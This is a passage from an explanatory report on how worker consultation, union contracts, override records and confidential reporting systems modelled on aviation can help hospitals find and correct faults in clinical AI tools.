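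If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The two sides appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an impartial chair, or a court appoints one. The chair votes only if a first vote produces no majority, and can then break the tie. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, although a labour court can overturn it if the committee exceeded its powers. The council can therefore delay the tool and influence the terms of its use, but cannot block it forever.

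A successful negotiation normally ends in a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to the staff. It might limit who can see the nurses' response times, bar the employer from using those times in discipline, and set a date for reviewing the tool.

The council has a right to consent because the tool can monitor nurses, not because it might give bad advice about patients. A less accurate tool that recorded nothing about staff might not need the council's consent. Section 87 also covers some rules on health protection at work, but only for employees. A council can still use its position to ask for more time to check alerts or a longer silent trial, and a hospital in a hurry may agree. If the hospital refuses, the committee probably cannot impose such terms merely because they would make patients safer.

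A January 2024 decision by the Hamburg labour court shows this limit. A medical technology company allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, and its works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused, partly because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts and so could not use ChatGPT to monitor them. The dispute was not about whether ChatGPT's answers were reliable enough for the work.

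This law also does not cover many frontline workers. Police forces, child protection offices and public hospitals follow separate rules on staff representation, and church-run hospitals have their own system. Even in private firms, the rights apply only where employees have elected a works council, and most German workplaces, especially small ones, do not have one.

### Spain's right to know how the algorithm works

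Spain changed its labour law in 2021, after a dispute over the status of food-delivery riders. The best-known part of the reform presumes that riders are employees. Another clause requires every company with a works council to tell the council about the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect working conditions or people's chances of getting and keeping a job.

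The Spanish rule is still only a right to information, but it gives workers more to use than the AI Act's notice does. Under the AI Act, a nurse might learn that software will set the rota. Under the Spanish rule, her representatives should also learn which factors the software uses, so they could point out that it ignores, for example, how sick the patients on each ward are. The rule would help little with a tool that scores patients, unless the scores also affected staff working conditions.

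### What the studies of worker representation measured

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools, in order to find the conditions under which workers gain influence. The comparison suits this purpose because the councils have broadly the same legal rights, so differences between the firms must come largely from something else, such as the council's expertise or the managers' attitudes. For the same reason, it cannot show what the rights themselves achieve, which would require a comparison with similar firms that have no works councils.

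*Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024), a study for EU-OSHA, reviewed 34 documents on AI systems that manage workers and added five case examples: a Swedish mining company, a Danish manufacturer, two small Spanish delivery cooperatives, German law and a Spanish guide to algorithmic management. In the mining and manufacturing cases, worker representatives took part in designing the systems, and Molina and colleagues conclude that this helped prevent risks to staff. They also found that negotiated solutions are much less likely where unions are weak.

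That pattern makes it hard to separate the effect of participation from the circumstances that allowed it. A company that invites its union to help design a system may already treat its staff well. Molina and colleagues chose the cases from earlier research and discussions with EU-OSHA, and compiled them from documents and one interview with a researcher. The risks they studied were stress, surveillance and loss of control over one's work. These can affect how carefully people check a tool, but the study did not measure this effect.

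An experiment in Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025) came closer to showing consultation in practice. Staff at three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the research team altered to affect productivity and job quality. After discussion, workers, managers and works council members agreed on a design.

Aloisi and De Stefano write that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality in this experiment. Milanez's own summary is more cautious, reporting only that the participants believed the agreed design did both. They could have been wrong, just as people in the earlier experiments were wrong about which chatbot or explanation helped them most. Negotiating over a simulation may also be easier than negotiating over a real system, when people could lose their jobs. The result is good evidence that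 the two sides can reach an agreement, but weaker evidence about how well the agreement would work.

The largest dataset comes from a 2022 OECD survey of 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found that both training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers.

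*AI on the Workplace*, a very preliminary draft by Domadenik Muren and Končan, adds a 2023 survey from Slovenia to data from seven OECD countries. In five of those seven, workers whose employers consulted them were more likely to say that their employer had adopted AI, but this was not the case in France or Ireland. The link was strongest in Germany. If a German worker without consultation had a 30% chance of reporting AI at their firm, an otherwise similar worker with consultation would have about a 58% chance. The equivalent figure for the United States would be 40%.

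The link between consultation and AI adoption does not show that consultation makes firms adopt AI. Employers have most reason to consult staff about AI when they are planning to introduce it, so adoption plans could lead to consultation. Well-managed firms may also do more of both. Workers supplied all the answers, and those whose employers discussed AI with them would be more likely to know that their firm used it.

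The same problem affects the OECD's finding about better outcomes. Suppose 70% of consulted workers and 50% of others say that AI improved their work. Consultation might account for the whole 20-point gap. But if good employers are also more likely to consult, and 15 points of the gap would have existed anyway, consultation accounts for only five. A single survey can't show which explanation is right. Comparing the same firms before and after they start consulting would provide better evidence, particularly if a new law required some of them to start.

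The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project is combining employers' records with new surveys to study how German works councils affect AI adoption, particularly the kind of AI firms adopt and how they use it. The project, which runs until September 2028, describes the role of worker voice as "largely unstudied". None of this research compares how many of a tool's mistakes workers catch with and without a right to consultation.

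### Bargaining in the United States

American workers have no general equivalent of a works council. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain with recognised unions over pay, hours and working conditions. Only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union, and an employer without a union usually has no duty to consult workers about a new tool.

Even a unionised hospital can argue that choosing clinical equipment is a management decision, but it must generally still bargain over the effects on nurses, such as heavier workloads or new grounds for discipline. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the hospital can usually put its last offer into effect. The union's main leverage is then a strike, which requires ten days' notice from health workers' unions.

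The law also excludes supervisors. In 2006 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that some permanent charge nurses were supervisors because they used independent judgement to assign work to other nurses. A charge nurse who uses a tool's risk list to assign staff might therefore have no right to bargain over the tool, despite knowing more than most about how it performs.

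Public employees' bargaining rights depend on state law. Pennsylvania's Public Employe Relations Act of 1970 does not require the state and its agencies to bargain over the "utilization of technology", but they must "meet and discuss" policies that affect working conditions if the union asks. This is closer to consultation than to co-determination, so a binding promise on AI depends largely on the employer's willingness to make one.

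Some states have added a right to be notified. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. Like most European rules, this requirement covers software that judges workers but not software that advises them about other people.

The protection matters because US and European employers appear to use software very differently. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Stan plausibly attributes the gap to the law, but the survey cannot rule out other differences in how American and European firms manage people. Most of the tools were not AI, so a law or contract that regulates only "artificial intelligence" would not cover them.

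### What a contract clause can change

A union contract can cover matters the statutes leave out, but much depends on the wording. The clauses in this table are illustrations, not quotations from existing contracts.

| Subject | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The hospital will tell the union before it uses a new AI tool | The hospital will give 90 days' notice, with test results and a list of the data the tool records about staff |
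| Joint committee | A committee will meet every three months to discuss technology | The union will choose half of the members, and no tool will go live until they have reviewed its silent trial or an arbitrator has ruled |
| Override | AI will not replace nurses' professional judgement | A nurse may act against a recommendation without prior approval, and doing so will take no more steps than accepting it |
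| Discipline | The hospital will not discipline a nurse solely because of an AI output | The hospital will not discipline a nurse for following or overriding a recommendation after a reasonable check |

Both notice clauses give the union only information, but 90 days with the test results would give it time to find an expert and ask for changes. A committee that only discusses technology amounts to consultation. The stronger version resembles German co-determination, but it would cover tools that affect patients as well as tools that can monitor staff.

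An explicit override clause matters because of a common principle in American labour arbitration, "obey now, grieve later", under which an employee who disagrees with an order should normally follow it and file a complaint afterwards, unless following it would be unsafe. This is reasonable for a dispute about holidays, but a nurse who thinks a triage score is too low needs to act before the patient gets worse, and she may not be certain enough of the danger to rely on the exception. With only the general statement about professional judgement, she would have to argue afterwards that it covered her decision.

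The word "solely" makes the weak discipline clause easy to avoid. A manager who wants to punish a nurse for ignoring a score can nearly always add another reason, such as a late entry in the patient's record.

A discipline clause can also protect overrides too strongly. The nurse in the earlier example faced twice as much blame for a mistaken override as for following bad advice, so she had to be two-thirds sure the advice was wrong before overriding it. If a contract reduced the blame for a mistaken override to half the blame for following bad advice, she would override when only one-third sure, and would reject some recommendations that were more likely right than wrong. Equal blame for both mistakes would set the threshold at one-half, which is the right level if both do equal harm.

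Requiring a reasonable check preserves some accountability. Without that condition, a nurse who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have the same protection as one who examined the patient. But the hospital and union would need to agree on what is reasonable when a nurse has 12 patients and one minute for each alert. Otherwise the busiest nurses would get the least protection from the clause.

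### Delay, cost and confidentiality

Employers object that consultation slows useful technology. *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026), a position paper on the Quality Jobs Act from the BDA, Germany's main employers' federation, says that the EU must not subject AI at work to more bureaucracy because numerous EU and national rules already cover it. That argument is stronger in Germany, where works councils already have a right to consent, than in countries where worker representatives can only be informed and consulted.

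Research on whether works councils delay new technology is mixed. Domadenik Muren and Končan summarise a 2018 German study in which firms with works councils had adopted less automation and digital technology, though councils seemed to encourage adoption in physically demanding work. A 2022 study of European firms found that those with worker representatives used more AI and related technology. These findings are all correlations, and firms with and without works councils also differ in size, age and industry. The studies also measure how much technology firms have, so a hospital cannot use them to predict how many weeks its own negotiations will take.

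Delaying a medical tool can harm patients. The warning system based on nurses' records seems to have prevented one death for every 250 patients. At a hospital with 4,000 such patients a year, delaying a tool that effective by three months would lead to about four more deaths. But a hospital cannot know beforehand that its tool is that good. A three-month delay to examine Epic's first sepsis model, which missed most cases, would have done much less harm.

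Employers and unions can avoid some of the delay by negotiating during a silent trial, when the tool cannot help patients anyway. A deadline would also help, because a union might otherwise hold up a useful tool to win a concession on pay. In Germany, either side can go to the conciliation committee when talks stall, although finding a chair and holding hearings takes time.

The cost objection has some basis, particularly for small employers. German employers pay for the works council's time, its expert and the conciliation committee. If an expert spent ten days reviewing a tool at €1,500 a day, the review would cost €15,000. Duke's sepsis project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or €320,000 at €40 an hour, so the review would add about 5% to that cost. A clinic buying a €10,000 program would pay more for the same review than for the software, so it would make sense for several clinics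 to share a review.

Very broad rules can also add burdens without much benefit. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems used in employment decisions, objecting that it would cover even harmless tools. A hospital that had to negotiate over its spelling checker would have less time to discuss its triage software. Limiting the strongest rights to tools that can seriously harm patients, the public or staff would address much of this objection.

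Employers also worry that worker representatives will reveal trade secrets. German law forbids works council members and their experts from disclosing business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential. Directive 2002/14 allows similar restrictions, and lets employers withhold information that would seriously harm the business. Representatives need to know how often the tool is wrong, for which patients, and what it records about staff. In most cases, they can do their job without seeing the source code.

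Secrecy rules can defeat the purpose of consultation if employers apply them to a tool's error rates and known faults. A works council member might learn that a triage tool misses many heart attacks in women but be unable to warn the nurses who use it. A hospital can prevent this when it buys the tool by requiring the supplier to let it share this information with all staff. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can take that into account before signing.

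## Learning from overrides and reports once a tool is in use

A hospital can warn its staff about a tool's faults only if it knows about them. A silent trial will reveal the common ones, but others appear months later, when the patients or the equipment change. A nurse who notices such a fault may correct the decision without reporting it, so other nurses run into the same fault.

### What to record and what to change

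To learn from daily use, a hospital needs to record the worker's first judgement, the tool's advice, the final decision and what later happened to the patient. Without the first judgement, reviewers cannot tell a nurse misled by the tool from one who would have made the same mistake alone. The software has to store that judgement before it shows the advice. Because this takes time, the hospital could ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) recommends that incident reports also identify the software version and, where possible, how often staff used it. Reviewers need the usage count to tell whether ten errors came from 100 uses or 100,000.

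Reviewers can then identify cases where workers accepted wrong advice or rejected good advice. If pharmacists keep accepting wrong doses for small children, the supplier needs to correct the software. If nurses dismiss good alerts because they get too many, a higher alert threshold may help. Sometimes the procedure is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. It went off needlessly when doctors opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Doctors who dismissed the alert were not disagreeing about the patient, and the hospital could fix the problem by changing the order of the steps or the alert's trigger.

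The hospital should then tell the worker who raised the problem what it changed, or why it changed nothing.

### Why an override rate says little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, is the easiest figure to collect. In each of these three invented wards, staff rejected 50 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5%.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 | 50 |
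| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accept | 10 | 110 | 45 |

Ward A has a good tool and careful staff. Ward B's tool is wrong three times as often, and its staff let most of the errors through, perhaps because they have stopped checking. In Ward C, nine out of ten overrides are mistakes.

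Reviewing the overrides would expose the problem in Ward C but not in Ward B, where four out of five overrides are correct, just as in Ward A. So the hospital also has to examine some of the recommendations that staff accepted. A random sample of 50 accepted recommendations from Ward B would include about six wrong ones on average, compared with fewer than one from Ward A.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. According to *Why do users override alerts?*, clinicians accept only about 10% of alerts from decision support tools, sometimes for good reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert may have worked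 despite being overridden.

The reasons staff enter for overriding alerts are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%, which gives a reviewer no information about the patient. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves, 68% were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". Optional feedback is also sparse. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a pilot in which clinicians rated only 47 of 815 AI answers. A hospital will probably learn more by reviewing a small random sample properly than by requiring a reason for every override.

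### How aviation protects people who report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but the company had no way to share the warning with other airlines, as Hooey (2021) explains in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

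The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by setting up a confidential reporting programme. It asked NASA to run it, because pilots are more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened, and gives a name and phone number on a separate identification strip.
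2. Two experts read the report within three days, and NASA staff can call the reporter to ask for details.
3. NASA returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes anything from the report that could identify the people involved.
4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.

In its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. To encourage reporting, it also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation it learns of in some other way, provided that the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days, did not commit it deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or evidence of incompetence.

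Reporters describe problems such as near misses, confusing charts, failed equipment and over-reliance on automation. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation at critical stages of a flight. They also helped change the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes clear that watching the instruments is a job. NASA is judging its own programme here, and concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

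Airlines also run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee reviews employees' reports. One member represents the company, one the FAA and one the employees, usually through their union. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee works by consensus, meaning every member can accept a decision even if it is not their first choice. If the members cannot agree on a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

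The airline generally may not use a report to discipline anyone, although it can act on evidence it obtained separately. The protection does not cover reckless or intentional violations, crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, or lying. The company can refuse the committee's recommended changes to its procedures, but the programme's manager records the reason. People who file reports receive an answer, and once a year the committee checks whether its fixes worked and whether later changes have undone them.

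Neither system can measure how safe flying is. When reports to one set of these programmes fell during 2025, the foundation that runs them warned that employees might simply be reporting less, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). A low number of reports is therefore as hard to interpret as a low override rate.

### How few AI faults reach a regulator or supplier

Hospitals have long had reporting systems too, but *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that over 95% of the safety events documented in medical records are missing from official reports. AI makes underreporting worse because the person filing a report may not know that software played a part.

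The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its clinical staff two general-purpose chatbots, which they use to draft notes and summarise records. The VA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that a search of that system found no mention of AI.

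The chatbots very likely made mistakes. The review cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The VA's reporting form had no category for AI, and its medical records did not show which text a chatbot had written, so a safety manager could file a chatbot's error under whatever happened to the patient. The VA aims to add an AI category and train staff to recognise such events by April 2027.

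Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. (The four largest product types in the paper's table account for 82% of the reports, although the paper also says that fewer than five devices produced over 98%.) *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

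The other devices may be safe, or nobody may have reported their faults. Babic and colleagues point out that the companies with the most reports may just be the most diligent. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether a health professional had reported it. The FDA's categories also suit broken hardware better than software that gradually becomes less accurate for one group of patients.

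Suppliers seem to hear little from users as well. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a discussion at a European radiology congress, where the radiologist Hugh Harvey said that colleagues may see discrepancies with AI in up to 5–10% of their reports. Few of them will search the documentation for an email address to report one case. At 5%, a department that reads 50,000 scans a year with AI would have 2,500 discrepancies, more than twice the number of reports the FDA received nationwide in 14 years. This comparison shows how much information suppliers could be getting. It can't be used to estimate how many injuries go unreported, because Harvey's figure is an impression and he said that many discrepancies are harmless.

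ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened a confidential channel for reporting AI faults that uses some of aviation's methods. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety and quality managers, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% did not know whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey is too small to give a national rate. ECRI cannot promise people who report faults the protection that the FAA promises pilots, because it has no power over the employers and regulators who might punish them.

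### Who can switch a tool off

An override protects only one patient, so someone needs the authority to pause a tool when it starts to fail for many. Some nurses cannot even override a tool. In a survey described in National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, 29% said they had no way to override AI software that classified their patients when they disagreed with it. The union campaigns against unsafe uses of AI, and its respondents may not be typical. Research offers little guidance on how to divide this authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and work and found that only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

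In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI decided to pause Epic's sepsis alerts in response to nurses' complaints. It did not wait for proof that the model had become less accurate, which could have taken months. Some patients may have missed a useful warning because of the pause.

The EU AI Act will require employers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to believe it endangers people's health, safety or rights, but it does not specify which employee can make that decision. A committee that meets weekly can't respond in time to a problem a nurse notices at 3 a.m. A hospital could let the nurse in charge pause a tool until the next day, when the committee would have to confirm or reverse the decision. For some tools, a pause would do little harm. St. Michael's CHARTwatch sent two or three alerts a day, and about a quarter of the patients it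 flagged later deteriorated, so a one-day pause would lose less than one useful warning on average. Pausing a tool that staff can no longer work without would be much riskier.

### When feedback misleads

At the congress Carey covered, radiologists worried that a hospital could use their recorded disagreements with AI against them. Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. If the whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be the radiologist. But that radiologist may also be the only one still checking the AI's output. If a tool is wrong in 6% of cases, and nine radiologists override it in 1% of cases while a tenth overrides it in 6%, the tenth may be the one who is right. A manager has to look at the cases before drawing a conclusion.

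Disciplining staff based on override rates would also make the data less reliable, because staff can avoid attention by accepting everything the tool suggests. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the results of safety reviews out of personnel files, as airlines do, and a union contract can protect staff who override the tool honestly.

Another common failure is that nobody reads the reports. Nurses who report a fault three times and hear nothing have little reason to report it again. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant who spoke at the same congress, described a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI finding inside their usual software, and stressed that somebody must check what they reject. He also wants a committee with the power to withdraw a tool.

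Developers can also turn a tool's mistakes into training data. Suppose a tool wrongly calls 100 abnormal scans clear, and radiologists working alone would spot the abnormality in 80 of them. When they see the tool's answer, they give up 60% of those correct judgements, like the worker in the earlier example, and report only 32 scans as abnormal. If the developer retrains the tool on their final reports, 68 of the 100 scans will have the wrong label, compared with 20 if the radiologists had worked alone. The new version may then repeat the old one's mistakes, and the rising agreement between staff and software may look like progress. Developers can avoid many of these labelling errors by training on later test results or on judgements that staff recorded before they saw the tool's advice.

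Test results can mislead too if only some patients have the test. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that data sets limited to patients with complete tests may leave out low-risk lumps. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 thyroid lumps, and biopsies of those 200 find 60 cancers. Doctors don't biopsy the other 800, of which 16 are cancerous. The tool has found 60 of 76 cancers, or 79%, but in the hospital's records it appears to have found them all. Following up a random 100 of the 800 would reveal two of the missed cancers on average, though there is a 12% chance it would reveal none. Doctors could follow up with repeat scans, since a biopsy is hard to justify when the risk is so low.

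Acting on a correct warning can make it look false. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never deteriorates, a log that records only outcomes will count the alert as a false alarm. Retraining the tool on that log would lower its scores for patients like those it had helped most. Recording the treatment as well as the outcome would let reviewers spot such cases, although they often could not tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway.
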